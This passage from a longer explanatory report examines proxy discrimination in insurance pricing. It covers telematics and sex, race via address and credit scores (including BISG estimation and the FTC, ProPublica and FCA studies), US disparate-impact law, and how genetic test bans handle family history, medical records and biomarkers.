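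The variables that mattered most in that model included how often people drove, how far they drove and how much they drove in the evening rush hour. None of the top telematics variables concerned manoeuvres such as hard braking, perhaps because drivers behave differently when they know a device is monitoring them. Even if men drive more on average, an insurer that charges for time on the road and distance is not merely using them to guess a driver's sex, because both directly affect the chance of an accident.

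It is less clear how accurately driving data reveal sex. *A Choquet Fuzzy Integral Vertical Bagging Classifier for Mobile Telematics Data Analysis* (2019) presents a machine-learning method designed to identify a driver's sex from a phone's sensors. According to the paper, there was no known reliable way to do this with phone data at the time. Better methods since then may well have made it easier.

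Telematics is unlikely to replace the other rating factors, though. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) analysed data from a major European insurer and found that a model using only driving data predicted claims better than one using only traditional factors, but a model using both did best. Insurers therefore have a reason to keep pricing by car and address, and those factors can reflect any effect of sex that the driving data miss.

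Insurers also have no driving data on a new customer. *Synthetic Dataset Generation of Driver Telematics* reviews a study of 6,984 drivers under 30, which found that three months of data may be enough to estimate risk well. Until then, the insurer has to rely on facts such as the type of car and the driver's address. Sex is therefore most likely to affect a young driver's first quote, when premiums are highest.

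## Race, neighbourhood and credit scores in insurance prices

Insurers usually know a customer's sex but rarely record race, so researchers studying whether prices reflect race must get data on it elsewhere or estimate it. Most of the dispute concerns two kinds of permitted data, customers' addresses and their credit histories.

### From redlining to pricing by territory

Redlining means refusing to serve a district, or overcharging it, because of who lives there. The name comes from the red lines that American lenders and insurers drew on maps around areas they wanted to avoid, many of them Black neighbourhoods. An insurer that avoided a district because its residents were Black was deliberately using address as a proxy for race.

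Insurers can also avoid a district without turning anyone away. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress by the US consumer protection agency, considers a law that stops insurers from refusing customers or charging them more because of location. Under such a law, insurers would still have a reason not to open offices, advertise or work with agents in riskier areas.

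An insurer can charge more in districts where many Black people live without any interest in race. Suppose it bases each district's prices on past claims there, and most Black residents live in a dense city centre where drivers of every race have more crashes. The average Black driver pays more than the average white driver, so the pricing has a disparate impact. But district is not serving as a proxy for race, because a white driver in the centre costs just as much to insure.

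Address becomes an unintended proxy for race if Black drivers have higher average claims than white drivers with the same permitted data, perhaps because more of them have to park on the street and the insurer doesn't ask about parking. White residents of mostly Black districts then pay part of the difference, and Black drivers who live elsewhere avoid most of it.

A shortage of data can also cause a disparity. California lets insurers combine neighbouring ZIP codes (US postcodes) if each has too few claims to price separately. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, the methodology for its 2017 investigation, the insurers with the largest racial disparities in California used this rule. The grouping often gave risky, thinly populated areas a lower price than the state's own loss figures implied. A city district with the same losses gets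 no such discount, which creates a racial gap if most of its residents belong to minorities.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Researchers need data on race to tell these cases apart. The Federal Trade Commission got it from Social Security records, and Texas regulators used state public safety records and a list of Hispanic surnames. Most insurers can't get the data in either of these ways. The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to study disparities in health care.

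BISG combines two sets of census figures: the racial mix of people with each surname and the racial mix of each small area. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with surname *s* in area *g* belongs to racial group *r*:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(r | g) / P(r)

P(r) is the group's share of the national population. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the researcher calculates the right-hand side for every group and divides each result by their sum. Both sets of census figures already reflect how common each group is nationally, and dividing by P(r) avoids counting this twice. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

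With invented round figures, the calculation for one person looks like this:

| Group | National share | Share of people with the surname | Share of area's residents | Right-hand side | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12% | 50% | 60% | 2.500 | 91.4% |
| White | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0.200 | 7.3% |
| Other | 28% | 10% | 10% | 0.036 | 1.3% |

If the same person moved to an area that was 5% Black, 85% white and 10% other, the probability of being Black would fall to 26%.

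A variant called BIFSG also uses the person's first name, multiplying each group's figure by the frequency of that name within the group. If the person in the mostly white area had a first name four times as common among Black people as among everyone else, the probability would rise from 26% to 58%.

Elliott and colleagues tested BISG in 2009 on 1.9 million members of a health plan who had reported their own race. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.76 with the members' answers. By the R² rule, permitted data that predicted race this well would preserve about 58% of any price gap that race itself caused. Given one person who belonged to a racial group and one who didn't, BISG assigned the first person a higher probability of belonging to it about 93% of the time.

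Accuracy varies by group. Elliott and colleagues found Native American and multiracial people hard to identify. Many Hispanic and Asian surnames are distinctive, but Black and white Americans share many surnames, so estimates for these two groups depend heavily on address. Voicu (2018) tested both methods on mortgage applicants and found that first names improved accuracy for every major group. The gains were small overall and largest for Black applicants, for whom BISG worked worst.

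These errors can distort a study of prices, because the method is most likely to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas. Suppose half of a state's Black drivers live in mostly Black areas and pay $1,400, while the other half live in mostly white areas and pay $1,000. They pay $1,200 on average, but a researcher who counts people as Black only if their estimated probability of being Black exceeds 80% will miss most of those in mostly white areas and put the average close to $1,400.

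### How much of a credit score's effect is a proxy for race

The best evidence on proxying by race in the United States comes from a Federal Trade Commission study that had data on customers' race. Congress ordered the study in 2003 to find out whether credit-based insurance scores act as a proxy for race. These scores summarise a person's late payments, debts, applications for new credit and length of credit history. Insurers use them to predict claims, not whether customers will pay their premiums.

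The commission studied motor policies from 2000 and 2001, sold by five insurers with 27% of the market. The insurers had already supplied the same data for a study that industry associations commissioned. The commission found large racial differences in scores. The typical Black customer scored higher than only 23% of all customers, the typical Hispanic customer higher than 32%, and the typical white customer higher than 54%. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised the figures for Black and Hispanic customers only to 27% and 37%.

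To test for proxying, it then modelled claims with and without data on race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The table compares the tenth of customers with the worst scores to the tenth with the best:

| Type of cover | Relative risk, race and income left out | Relative risk, race and income included |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury to others | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage to own car | 2.03 | 1.93 |
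| Theft, fire and other damage to own car | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The commission found no proxying in coverage for damage to other people's property. The larger drop for theft and fire may be misleading, because the commission's measure of local risk came from accident claims and captured theft poorly. Scores also predicted claims within each racial group. Among Hispanic customers, for example, those with low scores had higher expected claims than those with high scores.

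Using scores raised the predicted risk of Black customers by 10% on average and that of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. When the commission estimated the scores' effect in models that included race and income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. Proxying therefore accounted for about a ninth of the increase for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers, and the rest was disparate impact without proxying. In their mortgage study, Fuster and colleagues similarly attributed most of the disparity from better prediction to something other than inferring race from other data.

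Location was at least as much of a proxy as credit scores were. The commission's measure of local risk raised predicted risk by 5.4% for Black customers and 3.3% for Hispanic customers. When the models included race and income, these effects fell to 4.7% and 2.2%, a reduction of about an eighth for Black customers and a third for Hispanic customers.

These fractions measure how much of the score's effect comes from race. The proxied share is a different quantity, but it was probably small too. Before the commission added scores to its models, insurers paid out 43% more in collision claims for Black customers than for otherwise similar white customers, and 48% more for bodily injury. The score restored roughly one percentage point of these differences by acting as a proxy for race. But the data are 25 years old, and an insurer with many more variables could restore more.

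Consumer groups disagreed with the commission's conclusions. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said the report "downplays its own findings about the racial impact of insurance scoring". The two sides were measuring success differently. A proxy effect of one percentage point is reassuring if a ban is meant to stop insurers from inferring race, but the full 10% matters, whatever its source, if the ban is meant to counter the effects of past discrimination.

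Some critics suspected that scores were a proxy for income. Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, tested this on households that had bought both motor and home cover from one US insurer. To measure income, they used the insured value of each home, taken from the home policy, and the median income of the neighbourhood. They found that the score did not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of motor claims. The result weakens one explanation of why scores predict claims, but it does not establish whether scores have a disparate impact or act as a proxy for race.

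### Premiums and losses by ZIP code

ProPublica instead examined whether insurers charge more in minority neighbourhoods than claims there justify. It requested loss data by ZIP code from every state, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any. It then compared average losses with quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a clean driving record, so that address was the only rating factor that varied.

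In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged an average of over 10% more in minority ZIP codes than in white ones with similar losses. So did 9 of 18 insurers in the riskiest areas of Texas and 8 of 21 in the riskiest areas of California. Within Chicago, where state law makes each insurer charge a single price for bodily injury cover, only eight insurers had a gap of more than 10%.

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, called this a basic statistical error. In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, Lynch (2017) objected that ProPublica had compared the losses of all drivers in an area with the premium of one driver. In Lynch's example, people cost $200 to insure if they drive 10,000 miles a year and $100 if they drive 5,000, wherever they live. If everyone in a minority area drives 5,000 miles, average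 losses there are $100. Lynch argued that a newcomer who drives 10,000 miles should pay $200, and that charging this driver twice the local average is not discrimination.

That example doesn't quite answer ProPublica, which compared areas with similar average losses, but a modified version does. Suppose average losses are $200 in both areas, but people in the white area drive 10,000 miles on quiet roads and people in the minority area drive 5,000 miles on dangerous ones. Each mile in the minority area costs twice as much to insure, so a driver who covers 10,000 miles should pay $200 in the first area and $400 in the second, although the areas' average losses are the same. City residents may well drive fewer miles in heavier traffic, so this is a serious objection.

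ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 kinds of driver and found consistent results (Insurance Journal, *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism*, 2017). But repeating the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because each imaginary driver still differs from the real drivers whose losses make up the local average.

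Lynch also pointed out that customers choose different limits on what their policies pay. If people in minority areas buy lower limits, their claims will understate what a policy with a higher limit would cost there. California's figures avoid this problem because they count losses only up to a common minimum. A smaller proportion of insurers exceeded 10% there than in Illinois, but California also regulates prices more strictly, so the comparison cannot show whether policy limits explain the difference.

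ProPublica could directly check its use of statewide losses for only one insurer, Nationwide, which had published its own losses by ZIP code in a California filing. Using those losses instead of the state's figures raised the disparity for one Nationwide subsidiary from 14% to 21%. Other insurers have not released such data.

The investigation shows disparate impact at the neighbourhood level, since the same driver gets a higher quote in a minority area. It cannot show proxying, because it has no data on the race or claims of individual drivers.

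### The British evidence

In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice raised the same question in 2022, when it requested 649 quotes for six invented customers across eight postcodes, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher where more than half the population belonged to ethnic minorities. The customers' cars, jobs and claims histories stayed largely the same, so most of the difference must come from the address. But eight postcodes are too few to separate ethnicity from other differences between places.

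Citizens Advice also looked at what people paid, using the household budgets of about 15,000 people who had asked it for help with debt (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, *Discriminatory Pricing*, 2023). After adjustment for age, sex and income, people of colour paid about £864 a year for car insurance and white people about £616. The analysis had no data on cars, mileage, claims or address, and people in debt are not typical customers. Both exercises are evidence of disparate impact but cannot show proxying.

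Lindholm and colleagues, who defined the discrimination-free price, tested for proxying by applying their method to confidential motor insurance data that included ethnicity, Bayes Business School reported in 2023. They found that standard pricing models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on price. This is evidence of proxying in a model fitted to real customers, though not in prices that an insurer actually charged. The school's report does not give the size of the effect, and the researchers said they were still working out how to measure its importance across a whole portfolio.

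The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, published the largest study in December 2025. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers that together had 57% of the market. They matched each policy to the ethnic mix of its local area, which typically had 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They also had the insurers' estimates of each customer's claims costs.

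Premiums and expected claims were both much higher in areas with more minority residents, and actual claims generally were too. Barakov and colleagues found a much smaller gap in premiums after adjusting for expected claims, age, policy type and whether the area was urban. In Luton, where 43% of residents belong to ethnic minorities, the gap fell from almost £300 to £28 on a premium of £627. The researchers suggest that operating costs, uncertainty or risks missing from the insurers' estimates could explain the remaining gap.

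The study is strong evidence that insurers do not add a large extra margin in minority areas, but much weaker evidence about proxying, because proxying may already affect the insurers' estimates of expected claims. Suppose minority drivers cost £100 more than other drivers with the same permitted data, for a reason the insurer hasn't recorded. In a district where half the drivers belong to minorities, the insurer will expect every driver to cost £50 more than a similar driver in a district with no minority drivers. Adjusting for expected claims removes that £50 from the comparison. Checking the estimates against actual claims doesn't reveal it either, because the district's claims are £50 higher on average.

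Other recent British work concerns poverty rather than ethnicity. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) describes how University of Bristol researchers collected over 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only her address. Quotes were 15% to 20% higher in more deprived areas for reasons that the researchers could not link directly to the risks they tested, such as crime and collisions. This shows a disparity by neighbourhood income, but not disparate impact or proxying by race.

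### Do territory and credit measure risk directly?

Insurers argue that address and credit history belong in prices because they measure risk. Lynch says that insurers do not collect data on race or income or use such data to set rates. The argument is easy to follow for territory, since traffic and theft vary from place to place and affect everyone who lives there. The argument for credit history is mainly that credit scores predict claims, and the finding that they do so within each racial group supports it. Insurers have also used telematics data to link credit scores with hard braking, which would make the score a sign of how people drive.

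The Federal Trade Commission also found that for every $100 of premium, insurers paid out $80 in claims to Black customers, $81 to Hispanic customers and $62 to white customers. If insurers had systematically overcharged minorities relative to risk, they should have paid out less per $100 to minorities than to white customers. The figures come from data on individual customers, so they avoid the main weakness of ProPublica's comparison. But they are national figures for 2000 and 2001 and could hide overcharging in particular districts.

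Critics answer that a credit score can predict claims without measuring what causes them. The commission itself said it lacked the evidence to choose between explanations of why credit scores predict claims. If the reason is that careless borrowers are careless drivers, a telematics device could measure careless driving directly, and a careful driver with bad credit would no longer pay more because of their credit score. Greater accuracy also doesn't resolve the objection that prices can pass on the effects of past discrimination.

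Insurers are right that most of the measured effect of credit and territory is not a stand-in for race. But the commission found that both partly act as proxies for race, so neither is a pure measure of risk. It also tried and failed to build a credit score that predicted claims as well as existing scores with smaller racial differences.

### Disparate-impact claims against US insurers

The Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, is the main federal law for bringing disparate-impact claims against insurers. It can apply to home insurance but not to motor or life insurance. State insurance law generally doesn't allow such claims, although Colorado has begun requiring insurers to test for racial disparities.

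In a 2013 rule, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out how these claims work. The claimant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The insurer can then defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate interest, such as pricing risk accurately. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. An insurer defending its use of credit scores would point out that the Federal Trade Commission looked for such an alternative in motor insurance and could not find one.

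Insurers wanted HUD to exempt decisions based on risk, and sued when it refused. In 2014, in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan*, Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer ordered HUD to explain its refusal better. She called insurers' liability a "longstanding and difficult question" that the courts had not resolved. Insurers also rely on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which generally stops federal laws from interfering with state insurance regulation unless those laws specifically concern insurance.

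The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but stressed that a statistical disparity alone is not enough. HUD adopted a narrower rule in 2020 and largely restored the 2013 version in 2023, according to Financial Services Perspectives. A federal court upheld HUD's position in September 2023, and the insurers' appeal was still pending in December 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026).

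By then the federal government no longer supported disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On 14 January 2026 HUD proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules altogether. It argued that courts should decide whether a practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), civil rights and consumer groups urged HUD to keep the rules.

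Customers can still sue, because neither an executive order nor the removal of a rule can repeal the Fair Housing Act or overturn *Inclusive Communities*. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of a disparate-impact case to proceed in 2023. The claimants alleged that the insurer's way of screening home insurance claims subjected Black customers to more scrutiny and delay. But customers can expect little help from federal agencies. Without HUD's rule, customers would also lose its explicit refusal to exempt insurers, and each court would have to decide whether pricing by risk is a complete defence.

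## Genetic test bans and the data that can stand in for a test

Most bans on insurers' use of genetic information forbid them to use test results. An insurer can also learn something about a customer's genes from medical records, proteins in the blood or relatives' illnesses. Whether it may use that information depends largely on how the law defines a genetic test.

### What each law covers

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) counts family history as genetic information but leaves life, disability and long-term care insurance to the states. Since 1 October 2025, Maryland has barred life and disability income insurers from using genetic tests or genetic information against customers, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Life Insurance and Disability Income Insurance Cannot Use Genetic Test Results*. California's governor signed a similar act, AB 1798,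 on 30 September 2026, and Californian laws usually take effect the following January.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1798* (2026) describes an April version of the California bill that let insurers use genetic test results from medical records for policies above $1.5 million. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026), has no such exception. Instead, an insurer may use a result to rule out an adverse finding suggested by the applicant's medical record. The result must be in that record and must not come from a test sold directly to consumers. The applicant must also have consented in writing or supplied the result.

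Canada's 2017 act applies to anyone who sells goods or services or makes a contract, including life insurers. Britain relies on an agreement between the government and the insurers' association. The agreement began as a moratorium in 2001 and later became a code. Under the 2018 code, insurers could ask for only one predictive test result, for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000.

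Australia also had a voluntary scheme, under which life insurers agreed from 2019 not to ask for genetic results unless an applicant wanted more than a set amount of cover, such as A$500,000 payable on death. Parliament replaced this with a statutory ban that has no such limits (Regulation Tomorrow, *Protecting genetic information is no joke*, 2026). The ban came into force on 8 October 2026, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, 2026). It protects test results and information about whether a person or a genetic relative has had a test, plans to have one or has been advised to have one.

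The four statutes that apply to life insurers treat the main alternatives to a test result differently:

| Information | Canada | Australia | Maryland | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives' illnesses | Insurers may use them | Insurers may use them | Outside the definition of a genetic test | Insurers may ask about them |
| Genetic result in the medical file | Usable only with written consent | Insurers may not seek it, and may use it only if volunteered and harmless to the applicant | Insurers may see it but not use it | Insurers may see it but not use it, except to rule out an adverse finding |
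| Diagnosis based on a genetic test | No explicit rule, but applicants must disclose relevant health facts | Usable | Usable if clearly related to the risk | Usable |
| Proteins and other biomarkers | Outside the definition | Covered if the test aims to detect variants or predict disease | Covered if the test detects a genetic change | Outside, unless the test aims to obtain genetic information |

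### Family history

Family history is the oldest substitute for a genetic test. Australia's life insurers supported the new ban but pressed to keep their right to collect family medical history, according to *Latest submissions*, a page by their trade body, CALI. *Genetics and Personal Insurance* reports that Canadian genetic counsellors told patients that family history might affect their chances of getting cover more than a test result would.

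For Huntington's disease, family history gives an insurer about half the information a genetic test would. Nearly every carrier has an affected parent, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. If 100 carriers applied for life insurance, along with 100 non-carriers who also had an affected parent and many thousands of people without one, family history would separate the first 200 applicants from the rest but wouldn't show which of them carried the gene.

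An insurer that knows only about parents must treat each of those 200 people as having a 50% chance of being a carrier. It charges each carrier half the extra cost the gene causes, and the average non-carrier almost nothing extra. By the rule given earlier, the proxied share is close to 50%. The real figure would be lower if some parents died undiagnosed. An applicant who has reached old age without symptoms also has a lower chance of being a carrier.

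Family history reveals much less about genes when a disease is common and has many causes. *Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment based on personalized risk stratification* (Reveiz, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,055 women in Ontario and Quebec who had just had their breast cancer risk assessed. Half had a family history of the disease, but the assessment placed only 5% in the highest of its three risk groups. The women had volunteered, so these figures are not estimates for the general population. The project also did not test them for rare high-risk variants such as those in the BRCA genes.

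### Results and diagnoses in medical files

Insurers sometimes receive genetic results they never asked for in medical records that applicants allow them to read. Maryland and California let insurers read these records but not act on the genetic results. An applicant would find it hard to prove that a result influenced a decision if the records also contained other reasons for it.

Australia tries to keep genetic test results away from insurers. Its definition of soliciting includes asking for a kind of information that contains these results. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, this is meant to stop insurers from requesting full medical records that may include them. An insurer that receives a result by accident may file or dispose of it, but may not use it.

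Australia, Maryland and California let insurers use a diagnosis, even if a genetic test helped a doctor reach it. The Australian Treasury's *Insurance Contracts Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance) Regulations 2026* (2026), a draft explanatory statement, gives the example of Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of colon cancer. An insurer may not use a test showing that an applicant has Lynch syndrome, but it may use a diagnosis of colon cancer.

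The draft applies the same distinction to Huntington's disease, where doctors use one name for both the gene variant and the illness. A positive test in a healthy person is protected, but a diagnosis based on symptoms is not. The ban therefore lets carriers, almost all of whom eventually fall ill, buy cover at an ordinary price until symptoms appear.

#### Favourable results

Australia and California let insurers use favorable genetic test results. In Australia, an insurer may use a result that an applicant volunteers if the insurer did not ask for it, there is written consent, and the use does not disadvantage the people covered by the policy. This helps someone whose parent had Huntington's disease and who has tested negative.

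Allowing applicants to volunteer negative results also makes family history more revealing about everyone else. If 40 of the 100 non-carriers with an affected parent do so, the 160 remaining applicants include all 100 carriers, and each has a 63% chance of being a carrier instead of 50%. The proxied share also rises to about 63%. If every non-carrier volunteered a result, only carriers would remain, and an insurer could identify them all from the lack of a result.

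Both laws stop insurers from considering whether someone has taken a test, so an underwriter may not openly reason this way. But an insurer that sets prices from past claims would find that customers who have an affected parent and haven't volunteered a test result cost more than they used to. Its model would raise their price without anyone at the company drawing the inference.

### Biomarkers and risk scores

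A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein. Doctors can now use blood tests to measure amyloid and tau, the proteins characteristic of Alzheimer's disease. Biomarker tests can detect the beginnings of such diseases years before symptoms, but many don't look for a gene variant, so a ban on genetic tests may not cover them.

In Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), the bioethicist Emily Largent says US federal law gives the least protection to people who test positive but have no symptoms. Disability law generally presumes that a person has symptoms, and GINA doesn't apply to biomarkers. Maryland's definition of a genetic test covers analysis of proteins and metabolites only if it detects a change in chromosomes, genotypes or genes, which a test for amyloid doesn't do.

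An amendment to Illinois's Genetic Information Privacy Act will extend it to biomarker information from 1 January 2027, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*. The group, which campaigned for the change, says the protection applies to employers and health plans.

Federal law already stops health insurers from pricing individual cover by medical history, so the larger gap is in life, disability and long-term care insurance. A separate Illinois bill, *SB2799*, would extend the act's rules to those insurers. It was waiting for its second reading in the state senate in February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page on the bill.

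Biomarkers are hard to define without including routine medical tests. The California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 1798* (2026) describes an early version of the bill that barred insurers from requiring biomarker tests. That version defined a biomarker as any objectively measured indicator of normal or disease processes, or of the body's response to a treatment, which would have included cholesterol and blood sugar. The final act leaves out biomarkers and exempts routine blood and urine analysis.

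Australia's definition of a genetic test may raise the same difficulty. *The use of genetic testing results in life insurance*, from the Actuaries Institute, says the definition includes tests of proteins, biomarkers or metabolites that aim to detect, infer or predict genetic variants, or to "predict disease risk". Read literally, that could include a cholesterol test. Insurers are still allowed to use signs and symptoms of disease, but it isn't clear whether high cholesterol in a healthy person is a sign of disease or only predicts it.

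In Canada, the uncertainty extends to scores based partly on DNA. Reveiz and colleagues examined BOADICEA, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer from genetic variants, family history, breast density, hormones and lifestyle. The model produces a level of risk rather than a direct result of the DNA, RNA or chromosome analysis that the Canadian act refers to.

Canadian courts read a statute's words in light of its purpose, which for this act is to prevent genetic discrimination. But Reveiz and colleagues point out that a precise definition carries great weight, and that a broad reading could also cover family history, which insurers are allowed to collect. They conclude that the act may not protect the risk level. If it does not, a life insurer could ask for the risk level, and the consent clause in a standard application form would usually be enough to obtain it.

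However, the act forbids using a person's genetic results without consent, and an insurer that relies on a score calculated from those results is arguably using them. Australia's wording leaves less doubt because it includes the "interpretation of information" derived from DNA.

Australia's definition also expressly includes epigenetic tests. These tests detect chemical marks that affect how genes work without changing the genes, and some use them to estimate how quickly a person is ageing. Rud and Uberoi (2025) report that insurers have adopted such estimates, and argue that Canada's act has not kept pace with the technology. An insurer that can measure ageing directly has little need to know which genetic variants a person carries.

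### Application forms in Canada

Researchers at McGill University compared life insurance application forms from before and after Canada's act to see whether the ban had changed what insurers ask (announced in "Still using genetic data?", McGill University, 2024). They reviewed 16 forms, which covered almost half of the life insurance companies in Québec, according to their summary in The Conversation, *Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act has only had a limited impact*.

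Only four companies explicitly told applicants not to submit genetic test results. The researchers also found that insurers could get around the law by asking broad questions. For example, an applicant who must list every medical test or consultation may mention a genetic test, even though the insurer never asked for the result. Canadian insurers can cancel a policy if the customer withheld relevant information, and fear of this makes applicants more likely to mention the test.

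The study is good evidence that the act changed insurers' forms very little. It does not show that insurers used the results they received, because the researchers examined forms and not decisions. An insurer could receive a result through a vague question and ignore it, as the law requires unless the applicant has consented in writing. Australia's ban forbids encouraging people to provide results, and applicants who withhold them do not breach their duty to disclose.

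### What insurers might infer from other records

The other possible substitutes for a test are less well documented. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Ban on use of genetic information in life insurance* (2025) recommended that the law also protect genetic information inferred from a person's ongoing medical care, including "risk surveillance", the extra checks doctors give people at high risk. For example, a healthy 30-year-old woman who has breast scans every year probably has a strong family history or a known variant. The definition Parliament passed does not mention inferred information.

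California's act may go further in this respect, because it forbids insurers to use genetic results "directly or indirectly", including information derived from them. Scans that a doctor ordered because of a positive test might count as derived information, but not those ordered because the patient's mother had cancer, and a list of appointments may not show the reason. An insurer's guess at a variant from family history and shopping records also falls outside the definition, because it doesn't come from a genetic test.

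Prescriptions could also reveal genetic information. Few 20-year-olds take cholesterol-lowering drugs, and one who does may have inherited high cholesterol. But a prescription usually follows a diagnosis, and insurers may use the diagnosis itself, so they gain little by inferring the gene from the prescription.

Online behaviour is the most speculative substitute for a genetic test. Prince and Schwarcz's example of a Facebook group for people interested in BRCA testing is hypothetical, and neither they nor the Australian Human Rights Commission measured how often inferences about a person's genes would be right. In the language-model studies described earlier, the models inferred age and sex, which affect what many people write about. A gene variant that causes no symptoms can show up in someone's writing only indirectly, through a relative's illness or an interest in testing.

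Family history is therefore the only one of these substitutes whose accuracy is well established, and for Huntington's disease that accuracy follows from how people inherit the gene. An insurer could plausibly infer a variant from some customers' browsing or shopping data, but this remains conjecture.

### A rare variant

A rare variant is much harder to infer, even with a good signal. Suppose 1 person in 400 carries a dangerous variant, and an insurer has a signal that flags 60% of carriers and 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the signal is probably better than most real ones.

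Out of 40,000 customers, 100 are carriers. The signal flags 60 of them, along with 399 of the 39,900 non-carriers. A flagged person therefore has a 13% chance of being a carrier. If carriers cost £1,000 a year to insure and everyone else costs £200, as in the earlier life insurance example, prices look like this:

| Customers | Number | Price if the insurer could use tests | Price with the signal |
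|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers, flagged | 60 | £1,000 | £305 |
| Carriers, missed | 40 | £1,000 | £201 |
| Non-carriers, flagged | 399 | £200 | £305 |
| Non-carriers, not flagged | 39,501 | £200 | £201 |

The average carrier pays £263 and the average non-carrier £202. The gap has fallen from £800 to £61, so the proxied share is about 8%. By that measure, the ban works very well. The insurer's mistakes mainly cost the 399 flagged non-carriers, who pay about £105 too much and outnumber the flagged carriers by more than six to one.

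Reducing false alarms improves the inference more than catching extra carriers does. If the signal caught 90% of carriers but still flagged 1% of non-carriers, the proxied share would be 16%. If it caught 60% of carriers and flagged only 0.1% of non-carriers, the share would be 36%. Family history works well for Huntington's disease because very few people without the gene have an affected parent.

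An insurer with 40,000 customers might not find this signal in its own data, because 459 flagged people would produce few deaths in any year. It would need a larger pool of claims or outside medical research.

The proxied share also assumes that the insurer responds by changing the price, but life insurers can instead refuse or postpone an application. If this insurer refused everyone it flagged, 60% of carriers and 399 people who don't carry the variant would be unable to buy its cover. The low proxied share would then be a poor measure of how much the ban protected carriers.

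### Common variants

Many common genetic variants each raise or lower the risk of a disease very slightly. Researchers add up their effects in a polygenic risk score, which is one of the inputs to BOADICEA. Everyone has such a score, so an insurer would not be looking for a few carriers among thousands of customers.

Suppose the insurer wants to identify the fifth of its customers with the highest scores. If a signal flagged 60% of them and 1% of everyone else, about 94% of the people it flagged would be in that fifth. The proxied share would be 50%, compared with 8% when the same signal was used for the rare variant.

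A signal that accurate is unlikely, because a high polygenic score usually has no distinctive outward sign. If the insurer's data flagged 40% of people with high scores and 15% of everyone else, only 40% of those flagged would have high scores, and the proxied share would be about 6%.

The score may also add less to what the insurer already knows. Some variants, for instance, raise the risk of heart disease by raising cholesterol, and an insurer that measures cholesterol has already priced that part of the risk. The person then pays more for having high cholesterol, whatever its cause, and cholesterol is not acting as a proxy for the person's genes. The Actuaries Institute leaves open how well family history, lifestyle and insurers' other factors capture the underlying risk, and notes that the balance between genes and lifestyle differs by disease.

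A leak of polygenic information would therefore probably change prices slightly for many people, while a leak about a rare variant would affect far fewer people, but some of them could lose their cover.

### Does fear of insurers deter testing?

Governments justify these bans mainly on the grounds that people avoid genetic tests when insurers can use the results. *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* describes how Australian genetics professionals commonly advised clients to arrange life insurance before a test, and how some clients then declined the test altogether and so could miss early treatment for a serious disease.

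The number of people this affects is harder to establish. The ALS Association, a patients' group, wrote in support of California's bill that 28% of people in a randomised study declined genomic research because they feared insurance discrimination. The committee analysis that quotes the figure does not describe the study. If the 28% is a share of those who refused, not of everyone invited, the deterrent effect is much smaller than it seems. The group also wrote that over 60% of adults worry about how test results could affect their insurance, but many of them may still take a test.

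In the survey by Reveiz and colleagues, 49% of the women who answered thought that their breast cancer risk level could affect their ability to buy insurance, and only 21% thought it could not. All of them had agreed to the risk assessment, so fear about insurance had not deterred those who felt it. The survey does not measure how many other women stayed away, because it included only those who took part.

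The women's answers show that a ban may not reassure people. Half of them still expected insurers to take their risk level into account, even though Canada's act had been law for at least two years. They may well have been right, because the act defines a genetic test narrowly.
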